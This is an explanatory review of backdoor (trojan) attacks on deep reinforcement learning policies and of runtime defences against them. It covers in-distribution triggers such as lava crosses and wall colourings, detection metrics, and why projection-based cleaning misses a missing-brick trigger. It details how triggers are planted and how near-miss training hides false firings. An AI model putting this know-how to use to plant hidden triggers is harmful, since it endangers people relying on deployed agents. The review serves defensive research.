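# Detecting in-distribution backdoor triggers in deep reinforcement learning policies at run time

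## Backdoored policies and what a runtime detector does

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Developers use it for games, robotics, traffic control and communication networks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network, usually during training, and that appears only when the network observes a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the network performs normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A runtime detector monitors the deployed network and raises an alarm when the backdoor seems to have become active. Detection is hardest when the trigger is in-distribution, meaning that the unmodified environment can produce it, though rarely.

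### Observations, actions and rewards

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced a small grid game, Parameterized LavaWorld, that illustrates the basic terms. An agent has to reach a green goal square without stepping on orange lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, an extra row of three lava squares lies somewhere nearby, and the layout can change from one run to the next.

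At each step, the agent receives one observation and responds with one action, such as turning or moving forward. In the simplest version of the game, the observation is a 7 by 7 patch of the grid, with three numbers describing each square. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number that is positive when the agent reaches the goal. An episode is a full run, from the starting square until the agent reaches the goal, walks into lava or runs out of time.

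The policy is the neural network that turns observations into actions. It usually outputs a probability for each action (say, 90% for moving forward and 5% each for turning left and right), and the agent then picks one. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over an episode.

These experiments most often train agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains two networks together. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. Learning is driven by the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take there. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and PPO keeps each update moderate.

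Ashcraft and Karra trained their LavaWorld agents with PPO. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) also used PPO in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, where they built a detector for the same game and left other training algorithms to future work. Most detectors, though, are tested against two other attacks, one of which used an older actor-critic method, while the other used PPO for only part of the training.

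### What counts as a backdoor

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoor by its effect on action probabilities. Let x be an ordinary observation and f(x) the same observation with the trigger in it. Let B, C and T stand for the action probabilities of the backdoored policy, of a clean policy and of the attacker's target behaviour. A backdoored policy then meets two conditions:

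B(x) ≈ C(x) and B(f(x)) ≈ T(f(x)).

In LavaWorld, the first condition means that the agent walks around the lava like any well-trained agent, and the second means that it walks into the lava when it observes the trigger.

An earlier definition, from *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), uses total reward instead. The backdoored policy should earn about as much as a clean one without the trigger, and far less with it. A clean policy should also earn about the same whether or not the trigger is present. This last condition separates a planted backdoor from a scene that would lower any agent's reward, such as a wall of lava with no gap.

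The choice between the two definitions affects what a detector can find. An attacker's target behaviour need not lower the reward immediately, or at all. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, in which case a monitor that relies on a drop in reward will miss it.

### The two standard test attacks

Most evaluations of defences use the same two attacks. The first is the corner patch from TrojDRL, which was tested on six Atari games. The trigger is a 3 by 3 pixel block in the top left corner of the screen, in a shade that stands out against the background. In the targeted version, the agent responds to the patch with one fixed action, and in the untargeted version it acts at random. Targeted policies chose the attacker's action 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

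To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment, showed the patch at every step from then on, and counted the steps until the player lost a life. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the backdoored policies lost a life after 20 to 26 steps on average, about the time between two hits of the ball. A clean policy shown the same patch lasted 723 steps. With no patch, the backdoored policies lasted 621 to 741 steps and the clean one 613, so a user who only watched the agent play would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. When Yu and colleagues repeated the attack in their own tests, the average score fell from 445 to 33 in Breakout and from 16.9 to 2.1 in Pong.

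The second attack uses an opponent's behaviour as the trigger, so it needs no tampering with the picture. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) applies it to two-player contests between simulated four-legged "ants" or humanoids. When the opponent stands still for a short spell, which is a legal action, the victim starts playing to lose as quickly as possible. The victim's network has a memory, so it can keep playing badly after the opponent starts moving again. PPO trained only the fast-losing behaviour. The victim learned by imitating recorded games, some normal and some containing the trigger followed by fast losing.

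| Game | Clean policy wins | Backdoored policy wins, no trigger | Backdoored policy wins, trigger shown | Ties, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

These figures, which Wang and colleagues took from 1,000 games per setting, are less clear-cut than those for the corner patch. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the trigger mostly turned games into ties, and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. In Sumo, the backdoored policy was weaker than a clean one even without the trigger. In the ants' game, the victim still won almost a quarter of the time after the trigger, and in some of those games it may never have switched behaviour. This complicates scoring a detector, because a monitor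 that tracks the agent's behaviour has nothing to find in a game where the agent played normally.

### Who is defending, and with what

According to *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), practitioners take ready-made policies from vendors and public repositories because training an agent takes a lot of interaction data, reward design and tuning. The same supply chain shaped TrojAI, a research programme on backdoored models that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because the organisations that acquire them often have little or no view of the training data.

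Vyas and colleagues describe the resulting defender most fully, using the example of a self-driving car's owner who has the trained policy and a copy of the original, unmodified environment. The owner does not know whether a trigger exists, what it looks like or what it would make the car do, and lacks the resources to retrain the policy or run heavy computation while driving. The remaining option is to run the policy in the unmodified environment, record its normal operation, and raise an alarm on departures from it. After an alarm, the system can hand control to a human or replace the suspect action.

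The clean environment is a strong assumption, though a little weaker than it sounds when the trigger is in-distribution. "Clean" then means only that no attacker has interfered, and the trigger may still have appeared by chance while the defender was recording. Chen and colleagues do not require clean data, but they need a simulator to experiment in.

Defenders also differ in how much access they have to the policy. With white-box access, they can read its weights and activations (the numbers each neuron outputs as the policy runs). With black-box access, they can only supply observations and record the resulting actions. Chen and colleagues expect black-box access when a vendor offers the policy through a query interface or the model is too large to inspect. Access to action probabilities falls between the two. Guo and Huang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that STRIP and Neural Cleanse,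 two defences borrowed from image classification, need the full list of probabilities, while their own needs only the observed states and chosen actions. STRIP and Neural Cleanse therefore can't be used when a vendor provides only the final action.

A defence can also need different access to the model for finding a trigger than for repairing the policy. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for the trigger without the model's parameters, although Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that need them. Only the repair afterwards, which retrains the policy, changes the weights.

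### Policy, episode or step

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different things, and papers often slide from one to another.

One task is to decide whether a policy contains a backdoor. A buyer can do this before deployment and take days over it. Guo and colleagues train an opponent solely to make the suspect agent do badly, and treat the agent as backdoored if the opponent finds moves that reliably cause a collapse. Reese and colleagues report two main approaches in TrojAI: looking for statistical oddities in the weights, and working backwards to reconstruct the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues tried reconstruction on their Breakout agents, using Neural Cleanse. It recovered something close to the corner patch from a targeted policy but failed on an untargeted one. A positive result is a reason to reject the policy, but it does not show when the backdoor will fire.

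Another task is to decide whether an episode contains the trigger. Vyas and colleagues work at this level, classifying each episode as normal or abnormal. The hardest task is to decide whether the current step is triggered, using only what has happened so far. Guo and Huang aim for this because detecting the trigger at the current step can leave time to stop the action.

*BehaviorGuard* shows how easy it is to confuse the levels of detection. Yu and colleagues say the defender's aim is to find out whether the policy contains a backdoor, but their algorithm flags a "policy execution", which is a stretch of play. They introduce their results as a test of whether the method identifies trigger activations, then describe them as showing a separation between clean and backdoored policies. If a backdoored policy behaves slightly oddly all the time, as they argue, a detector could separate it perfectly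 from a clean policy and still be unable to tell when the trigger appears.

A detector's error rate per step also differs from its error rate per episode. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If the errors were independent, about 87% of clean episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a detector with a very low false alarm rate per step can still flag too many clean episodes to be usable.

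Timing also complicates detection when a trigger unfolds over several moves. In Wang and colleagues' games, the opponent stands still for a few steps and the victim falls over some time later. Whoever labels the data must decide whether the "triggered" steps are those with the motionless opponent, those with the falling victim, or both. Guo and colleagues found that the victim's accumulated reward revealed the backdoor only after about 40 steps. Most of the victim's episodes in Wang and colleagues' sample lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a reward-based alarm would come when the game was largely over.

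### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The table below shows invented counts for one detector at three thresholds, using 100 triggered and 100 clean episodes.

| Threshold | Alarms in 100 triggered episodes | Alarms in 100 clean episodes | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
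| High | 60 | 1 | 60% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 90 | 5 | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Low | 98 | 30 | 98% | 30% | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of triggered cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 90 out of 95 at the medium threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is low if either is low. It also depends on the proportion of triggered cases in the test, which matters when triggers are rare.

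AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. Joining the three invented points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of 0.96, so a randomly chosen triggered episode would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 96% of the time. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

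AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a deployed detector runs at a single threshold, and a user cannot tell from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect. The defender described above has no triggered episodes to tune on. Clean recordings are enough to choose a threshold with a tolerable false positive rate, but the defender can estimate how many real triggers it would catch only from attacks that other people have built.

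## Triggers made of ordinary scenery: lava crosses, wall colours and moving blocks

The two standard attacks differ in whether the environment can produce the trigger on its own, which matters for detection. An unmodified Atari game never draws a stray block in the corner of the screen, but an opponent in a two-player contest can stand still at any time. Ashcraft and Karra define this difference using Ω, the set of all observations that the environment can produce. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, while a "simple" trigger is a pattern in observations outside Ω. Later papers usually call simple triggers out-of-distribution.

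Ashcraft and Karra built examples of both. For simple triggers, they made two changes to the Atari game Boxing that would never occur in normal play. One multiplied the readout of the game's memory by ten and wrapped the results back into the allowed range, and the other greyed out the top left corner of the picture. The agents earned an average reward of 52 without the triggers, and −66 and −60 with them.

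Their main in-distribution trigger is in the lava game, where the extra row of three lava squares can touch the river and form a cross or a T. When the backdoored agent sees this shape, it walks into one of its squares instead of going to the goal. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger, and walked to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it. The attacker changed only what the agent learned to do when it sees a cross. The same crosses can appear in the game with its ordinary rewards, so the trigger lies inside Ω.

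Ashcraft and Karra also tried Pursuit, a game in which four agents chase a randomly moving target and try to surround it. The trigger is the moment when the backdoored agent is one step away from completing the surround, and the agent then holds back. Every successful hunt has to pass through this moment, but the trigger still meets the definition, because an observation belongs to Ω however often the environment produces it.

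Yu and colleagues instead sort triggers by duration into two kinds, and either kind can be in-distribution. An instant trigger fits into a single observation, like the corner patch or the lava cross, while a sequential trigger takes several steps, like the opponent standing still.

### Three games with triggers in the scenery

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, May 2025) described three more games with in-distribution triggers. The team, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also trained agents in a plainer LavaWorld with an out-of-distribution trigger, which is useful for comparison.

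Randomized LavaWorld replaces the river with ten single lava squares, placed at random on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent again has to reach the goal without touching lava. The main trigger is a cross of five lava squares, filling the middle row and middle column of a 3 by 3 block. When the agent sees the cross, it should walk into one of those five squares, and walking into any other lava does not count.

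In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a small room that contains either a key or a ball. It then goes down a corridor to a key and a ball in opposite corners, and has to pick the one that matches the object in the first room. It cannot see all three objects at once, so the policy network needs memory. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random in every episode. The trigger is a particular colouring of nine squares at the far end of the corridor (the End Trigger), of three squares in the starting room (the Room Trigger), or of all twelve. When the trigger is present, the backdoored agent picks the wrong object.

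Modified Safety Gymnasium replaces the grid with simulated physics. A three-wheeled car has to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while two or four teal blocks move around. Simulated LiDAR gives the car the direction and distance of nearby objects. The trigger is two blocks that stay at a fixed distance and fixed angles from the car, for example one on each side, and it makes the car drive to the red circle.

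In the table below, success with the trigger shown means doing what the attacker wanted. Ranges cover different network designs.

| Game | Policies analysed | Clean policy, no trigger | Clean policy, trigger shown | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 42 clean, 37 backdoored | 100% | 23–25% | 100% | 93% |
| Colorful Memory | 24 clean, 24 backdoored | 100% | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |
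| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 40 clean, 40 backdoored | 99% | 3–4% | 98% | 98% |

Some of these rates are guaranteed to be high because Ashcraft and colleagues analysed only the Randomized LavaWorld policies that scored at least 90% and the Colorful Memory policies that scored 100%. They did not filter the 80 Safety Gymnasium policies, so those rates better reflect how reliably the method plants a backdoor.

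NIST had already released agents from all three games as training data for the TrojAI competition, so researchers outside the team could work with them. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) covered Randomized LavaWorld, and NIST added Colorful Memory in the September 2024 round and Safety Gymnasium in the October 2024 round. Competitors had to identify which policies contained a backdoor rather than detect triggers during play.

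### Why clean policies score 25% in the lava test

A clean policy has no reason to walk into lava, yet it has a success rate of about 25% on the triggered test, probably because of the scoring rule. The agent sees only part of the grid, so it can sometimes reach the goal without seeing the cross. Ashcraft and colleagues count that as a success, because the backdoor could not have been activated. In the other two games the agent always sees the trigger, and clean policies score 5% or less.

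The same rule slightly inflates the backdoored policies' success rate. If they also missed the cross in a quarter of the episodes and went to the goal each time, those episodes would contribute 25 percentage points of the 93% success rate. The other 68 points would come from the 75% of episodes in which the agent saw the cross, so the backdoor would have fired in about 91% of those.

In about a quarter of the episodes that contain the trigger, a monitor of the agent's behaviour therefore has nothing to detect, as was also true of some episodes in the ants' game.

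### Backdoors that failed, and backdoors that fired too easily

Many training runs did not produce a working backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues compared the games over a wider set of triggers and settings, and counted a run as successful if the policy reached 95% on the task. In Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 backdoored policies (13%) reached that level when the trigger was present, compared with 242 of 360 (67%) in Colorful Memory and 239 of 240 in Safety Gymnasium. The threshold is strict enough that many of the Randomized LavaWorld policies in the table above, which averaged 93%, would have failed.

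In the plainer LavaWorld, where the trigger is out-of-distribution, 242 of 450 backdoored policies (54%) succeeded. That is four times the rate in Randomized LavaWorld, but the two games differ in more than the trigger, and the Safety Gymnasium result shows that a network can learn an in-distribution trigger almost every time.

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor did not generally harm ordinary play. Randomized LavaWorld looks like an exception, since all 496 clean policies passed the ordinary test there, compared with 622 of 741 backdoored ones (84%). A lower pass rate does little to protect the buyer, because an attacker can train many policies and deliver one that works.

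Backdoored agents in Colorful Memory showed the opposite fault, often picking the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly when the random wall colours resembled it. With nine squares and six colours, 45 patterns differ from the End Trigger in one square, 900 in two and 10,500 in three. An agent that misbehaved only on the exact pattern would do so by chance about once in 10 million episodes. If it also misbehaved on every pattern within two squares of the trigger, the rate would rise to about 1 in 10,700, and within three squares to about 1 in 880. Someone testing the policy for a few thousand episodes could well notice mistakes at that last rate.

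Ashcraft and colleagues reduced false firings by including near-misses in the training, with normal behaviour as the correct response. A careful attacker would presumably do the same, so defenders should not rely on false firings to expose a backdoor. False firings also make a detector harder to score. If the agent misbehaves on a near-miss and the monitor raises an alarm, a tester who counts only the exact trigger will record a false positive, even though the alarm was correct.

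### Why observations alone are not enough

The simplest runtime defence is to learn what normal observations look like and flag unusual ones. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect because most trigger detection methods rely on some form of anomaly detection. They did not test this, but Colorful Memory shows why it should hold.

The nine squares of the End Trigger can form 6^9 = 10,077,696 patterns. If each square's colour is chosen independently and uniformly from six, all the patterns are equally likely, so a detector that scores observations by their probability gives the trigger the same score as every other pattern. A detector that flags any new pattern would raise an alarm in practically every new episode, because even 10,000 recorded episodes would cover at most 0.1% of the patterns. The trigger can be distinguished only by what follows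 it, when the policy picks the ball after starting next to a key, or the key after starting next to a ball.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) generalises this point with a theoretical game about functions with yes-or-no outputs. The game does not involve reinforcement learning. An attacker starts with a function and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

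A defender who looks only at the input can do no better than chance. The trigger and the random input come from the same distribution, so any rule that ignores the function raises an alarm with the same probability a in both cases. The defender is then right with probability a when the backdoor is present and 1 − a when it is not, which averages to one half.

A defender who also examines the function can do better. The method that Christiano and colleagues analyse takes some random inputs, observes the function's outputs on them, and uses these examples to predict the output on the suspect input. If the actual output differs from the prediction, something may be wrong. The prediction can go astray when the examples include inputs on which the attacker altered the function, so the method uses small samples, repeats the prediction with fresh ones and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing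 power, the best achievable chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

Here F is the class of functions the attacker may use, and ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the altered function may differ from the original. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of F as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of outputs. Θ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. Defence therefore works well when F is simple and ε is small, and gets worse as either VC(F) or ε grows.

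There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to real policies. First, Christiano and colleagues also show, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can defend the very broad class of functions computed by polynomial-size circuits. Second, their positive results depend on the trigger being random, whereas a real attacker could choose it. Defence would then be impossible in their game, because the original and altered functions could swap roles without the defender being able to tell. Colorful Memory fits the random case because Ashcraft and colleagues drew each trigger uniformly from all possible patterns.

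*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a paper on poisoned training data, makes the related argument that every defence has to assume something about the attack, whether or not its designers state the assumption. For an in-distribution trigger, the assumption has to concern the policy's response. The defender might assume, for instance, that triggered behaviour involves unusual neuron activity or unusual action probabilities. Both are guesses about how backdoored networks work, and they need to be tested by experiment.

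### How often a trigger turns up by chance

The lava cross is far more common than the End Trigger. In MiniGrid, the open-source library behind both lava games, the stated size of a grid includes the walls around it, as the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* shows. An 11 by 11 grid therefore has 9 by 9 = 81 usable squares, or 79 without the start and the goal. If ten lava squares fall on those 79 at random, the probability that they cover five particular squares is

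(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) ≈ 0.0000112,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. The centre of a cross can be any of 7 by 7 = 49 squares. Multiplying by 49 gives about 0.00055, so a cross appears somewhere on the grid in roughly 1 episode in 1,800.

This rate is an estimate. It falls to about 1 in 2,400 if the corners of the 3 by 3 block have to be free of lava. The effective rate is lower still because the agent will not see every cross that appears. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, the original lava game always leaves a path to the goal. If Randomized LavaWorld also discards blocked layouts, the rate will change slightly.

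The estimate is still good enough to show a problem for detectors that learn from clean recordings. Vyas and colleagues calibrated their neuron monitor on 10,000 episodes of a related lava game. A recording of that length in Randomized LavaWorld would contain five or six crosses on average, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. The defender's "clean" data would therefore include a few examples of the backdoor being triggered.

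Ashcraft and Karra's agent failed in 3 of its 100 clean episodes. At that rate, 10,000 recorded episodes would contain about 300 ordinary failures, and a defender would have no reason to pick out the five or six walks into lava that the backdoor caused. A defender might notice them if the policy were otherwise perfect.

The harm these episodes do depends on how the detector sets its threshold. If it uses the highest suspicion score in the recording, one triggered episode can raise the threshold enough to hide the backdoor permanently. If it instead sets the threshold to allow alarms on 1% of clean episodes, half a dozen triggered episodes in 10,000 hardly move it.

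The Room Trigger in Colorful Memory is even more common. Three squares with six possible colours can form only 216 patterns, so the trigger would occur about 46 times in 10,000 episodes. The End Trigger would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at least once in that many episodes.

A cross is also more visually striking than a random colouring. A defender who thought to count the lava squares in every 3 by 3 block would find that five or more is unusual, and could catch every cross in view by flagging those blocks. This check would also raise a false alarm in roughly one clean episode in twenty, because five lava squares can fit into such a block in 126 ways and only one of them is a cross. But the check works only because the attacker picked a compact shape. Five lava squares spread out over the agent's field of view could serve equally well as a trigger, and the check would miss them.

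### Possible, likely and loosely defined

The phrase "in-distribution" does not distinguish triggers that are possible from triggers that are likely. The 2021 definition includes any trigger the environment can produce, from the Pursuit trigger, which occurs in every successful hunt, to an End Trigger that might not occur in millions of episodes. In the 2025 report, Ashcraft and colleagues describe in-distribution triggers as ones that occur naturally in the data the model observes during training, evaluation and deployment, which suggests that they occur much more often.

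Ashcraft and colleagues' own Safety Gymnasium trigger raises a further difficulty because positions there are continuous. Any exact arrangement of blocks has a probability of zero, so one can only measure how often the blocks come close to it. Two blocks may well drift into the right places for a moment, but Ashcraft and colleagues accept that a sequence in which they stay there while the car drives along would almost certainly be out of distribution. They propose calling such a sequence in-distribution if its probability is above zero and leave the remaining cases open. They add that the question does not arise for their policies, which have no memory and see one observation at a time.

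A detector can have a memory even if the policy has none. Two moving blocks that stay in exactly the same positions relative to a moving car would look unusual to a monitor that compares successive LiDAR readings, even though no single reading is unusual. So a trigger can be in-distribution for the policy but out-of-distribution for the monitor.

Vyas and colleagues use the term more loosely. They require the conditions to be "exceedingly rare" in nature and possible for an attacker to create deliberately. But they also write that triggers by definition should not occur naturally, which contradicts the idea that the environment can produce them. Their missing-brick trigger in Breakout looks like part of the game, but they acknowledge that the game's mechanics make it practically impossible. Ashcraft and Karra's definition would therefore class it as a simple trigger.

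### Whether these triggers are the greater threat

Ashcraft and colleagues consider in-distribution triggers more dangerous than artificial patterns, mainly because an attacker can activate them more easily. An attacker may need access to the data passing between the sensor and the network to show a policy an altered pixel pattern, and few systems allow this. Arranging objects in front of the sensor requires no access to the system. An attacker who only wants the policy to fail at some point may even be able to wait for the trigger to occur naturally. Ashcraft and colleagues also expect in-distribution triggers to transfer from simulation to the real world better than artificial patterns, though they have not tested this.

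The argument about access is weaker than it appears. A sticker on a stop sign, the best-known example from image classification, is out of distribution by their definition, yet anyone can put one up. Changes in lighting and viewing angle may stop the network from recognising the sticker, but the same could happen with an arrangement of ordinary objects. An attacker benefits from a trigger that can be placed physically, whether or not it is in distribution, and some in-distribution triggers are difficult to place. Repainting nine wall squares in exact colours, for example, may be harder than attaching a sticker.

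In-distribution triggers also carry a risk for the attacker that a pixel patch does not. The trigger may appear while the buyer is testing the policy and lower its score or make it visibly misbehave, and a suspicious buyer will probably discard the policy. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a rarer pattern, but then loses the benefit of a trigger that occurs naturally. The Randomized LavaWorld results suggest that in-distribution backdoors can also be hard to train.

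Ashcraft and colleagues call their environments toy problems and leave open whether, and by how much, in-distribution triggers are the greater risk. In all three games, the researchers controlled the simulator to present the trigger, by inserting lava squares, setting wall colours or steering the blocks. They therefore measured how policies respond to a trigger, but not how easily an outsider could produce one.

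## The missing brick in Breakout: cleaning observations before the agent sees them

A defence that can erase a trigger from observations does not need to recognise it. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed altering every observation before the policy receives it, to remove any trigger while keeping the ordinary content. The policy's weights do not change, and the defender never finds out whether a trigger was present.

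### How the projection works

The method treats an observation as a long list of numbers. In the Breakout test, the policy receives the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so one observation has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Some of them never change in normal play, and others always change together. Clean observations therefore vary in only some of the directions open to a list of that length. The defence works in four steps:

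1. Run the policy in the clean environment for n episodes and save one observation from each.
2. Subtract the average observation from each one and compute the covariance matrix, M = (1/n)(s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ), which records how the numbers vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of M. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the clean observations along it. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they span the "safe subspace".
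4. During deployment, replace each observation s with its projection, P(s) = (u₁·s)u₁ + … + (u_d·s)u_d, add the average back, and give the result to the policy.

The projection is the point in the safe subspace closest to the original observation. Anything that lies in a dropped direction vanishes.

Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so they dropped only directions in which clean observations hardly vary. In Breakout, this left about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions. The score fell when they kept too few directions, because part of the game disappeared, or too many, because part of the trigger came through. The recording also has to be large, since n observations cannot define more than n directions.

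The Breakout trigger was a 6 by 6 pixel square in the top left of the playing area, which made the agent stop moving. The experiments used recordings of up to 36,864 observations, and the score under attack rose with the number of observations until it matched the clean score. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, two dozen observations were enough. The trigger there was an unused byte, otherwise always zero, set to 255.

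### A three-pixel example

Suppose an observation has three brightness values: one for a corner pixel, one for a lower brick and one for an upper brick. The corner is always dark (0). The ball comes from below, so it removes the lower brick before the upper one. Normal play then produces only (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which we assume are equally common.

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1/3, 1/9 and 0, which correspond respectively to both bricks changing together, the bricks changing in opposite directions, and the corner pixel changing. The table shows how projection changes the three normal observations and two triggers.

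| Observation | Original | Two directions kept | One direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bricks present | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.83, 1.17) |
| Lower brick gone | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) |
| Both bricks gone | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.17, 0.17) |
| Trigger: lit corner | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.83, 1.17) |
| Trigger: only upper brick gone | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) |

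Keeping two directions removes the lit corner and leaves normal observations unchanged. It also leaves the missing-upper-brick trigger unchanged, although normal play never produces that pattern. Each brick is sometimes present and sometimes absent, so the safe subspace has to include every combination of present and absent bricks.

Dropping another direction removes this trigger, but the policy can then no longer tell a missing upper brick from a missing lower one, which it needs to do in normal play.

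### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let V* be the total reward that the best policy can expect in the clean environment, and V the total that the cleaned policy can expect under attack. Bharti and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

D is the length of an observation, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when the observation changes a little. The square-root term accounts for the harm from dropping directions that clean observations use slightly, and more data does not reduce it. Estimating the subspace from a finite recording introduces the error ε, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

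The proof covers total reward because a triggered action can look good at first. In Bharti and colleagues' toy example, the trigger makes the agent take an immediate reward of 1 and give up later rewards worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

The proof assumes that the backdoored policy plays optimally without the trigger, that its behaviour changes smoothly, and that triggered observations are not too large on average. Most of the result depends on a fourth assumption, that the trigger lies entirely in the dropped directions. Projection is linear, so P(s + trigger) = P(s) + P(trigger), and under this assumption P(trigger) is zero. Bharti and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation for future work to address.

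The theorem is also of little practical use for choosing the sample size n. The required n grows with D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 100 million. The recovery in Breakout is better evidence that the method can work with tens of thousands of observations.

### The missing-brick test

Vyas and colleagues tested the assumption by using the targeted TrojDRL attack to plant a backdoor in a Breakout agent, with a brick missing from the wall as the trigger instead of a patch in the corner. The trigger is 3 by 5 pixels, according to the notes to their code archived on Ecosyste.ms, and the agent responds to it by not moving.

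For comparison, they also ran the defence against the white corner patch, which they describe as 3 by 3 pixels, smaller than the square Bharti and colleagues report. The projection removed the patch, and the agent scored higher than the clean baseline. This shows that the defence worked as intended when they ran it.

The defence did not raise the agent's score against the missing brick at any sample size up to 32,768 observations. Vyas and colleagues then fixed the sample at 32,768 and varied the number of directions kept. Keeping 20,000 removed the corner patch and let the agent play well, but the missing brick still disabled the agent. The score improved slightly with more than 25,000 directions, and they stopped at 28,000, the largest number that Bharti and colleagues had tried.

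That small gain probably doesn't mean the defence was starting to work. Keeping more directions cannot remove more of a trigger, and at 28,000 the projection drops fewer than 1% of them. The gain may be noise, or the projection may have damaged the rest of the picture less. The paper's image of a cleaned frame still shows the hole in the wall, so the trigger had evidently reached the policy.

### Whether the missing brick is in-distribution

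By Ashcraft and Karra's definition, the missing brick is an out-of-distribution trigger that looks natural, although Vyas and colleagues call it in-distribution. Their blog post on Bentham's Gaze, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, describes such triggers as "not anomalous", but it places the hole in the middle of the wall, where the ball presumably cannot reach a brick surrounded by intact ones.

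The test therefore does not directly measure how well the defence works against in-distribution triggers, but it reveals a wider weakness, because the safe subspace also lets through some observations the game can never produce. The missing brick gets through for the same reason as in the three-pixel example. Bricks disappear all the time in normal play, so the recordings contain plenty of variation in those pixels.

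Triggers that really are in-distribution should survive this defence at least as well. Suppose one triggered observation makes up a share p of all clean observations, and let Λ be the total variance of clean observations in the directions the defence drops. That observation contributes p times the squared length of its dropped part to Λ, so that part can be no longer than √(Λ/p).

In Breakout, Bharti and colleagues dropped about 8,200 directions with eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁰, so the sum of those eigenvalues, Λ, is below about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the triggered observation occurs once in 10,000 clean ones, projection shifts it by less than 0.1. By comparison, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a shift of 1. The trigger would therefore pass through almost unchanged, assuming the recording is large enough to estimate the subspace well.

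Λ also appears under the square root in the guarantee. A small Λ strengthens the guarantee, but then the projection cannot remove a trigger that occurs naturally with any regularity.

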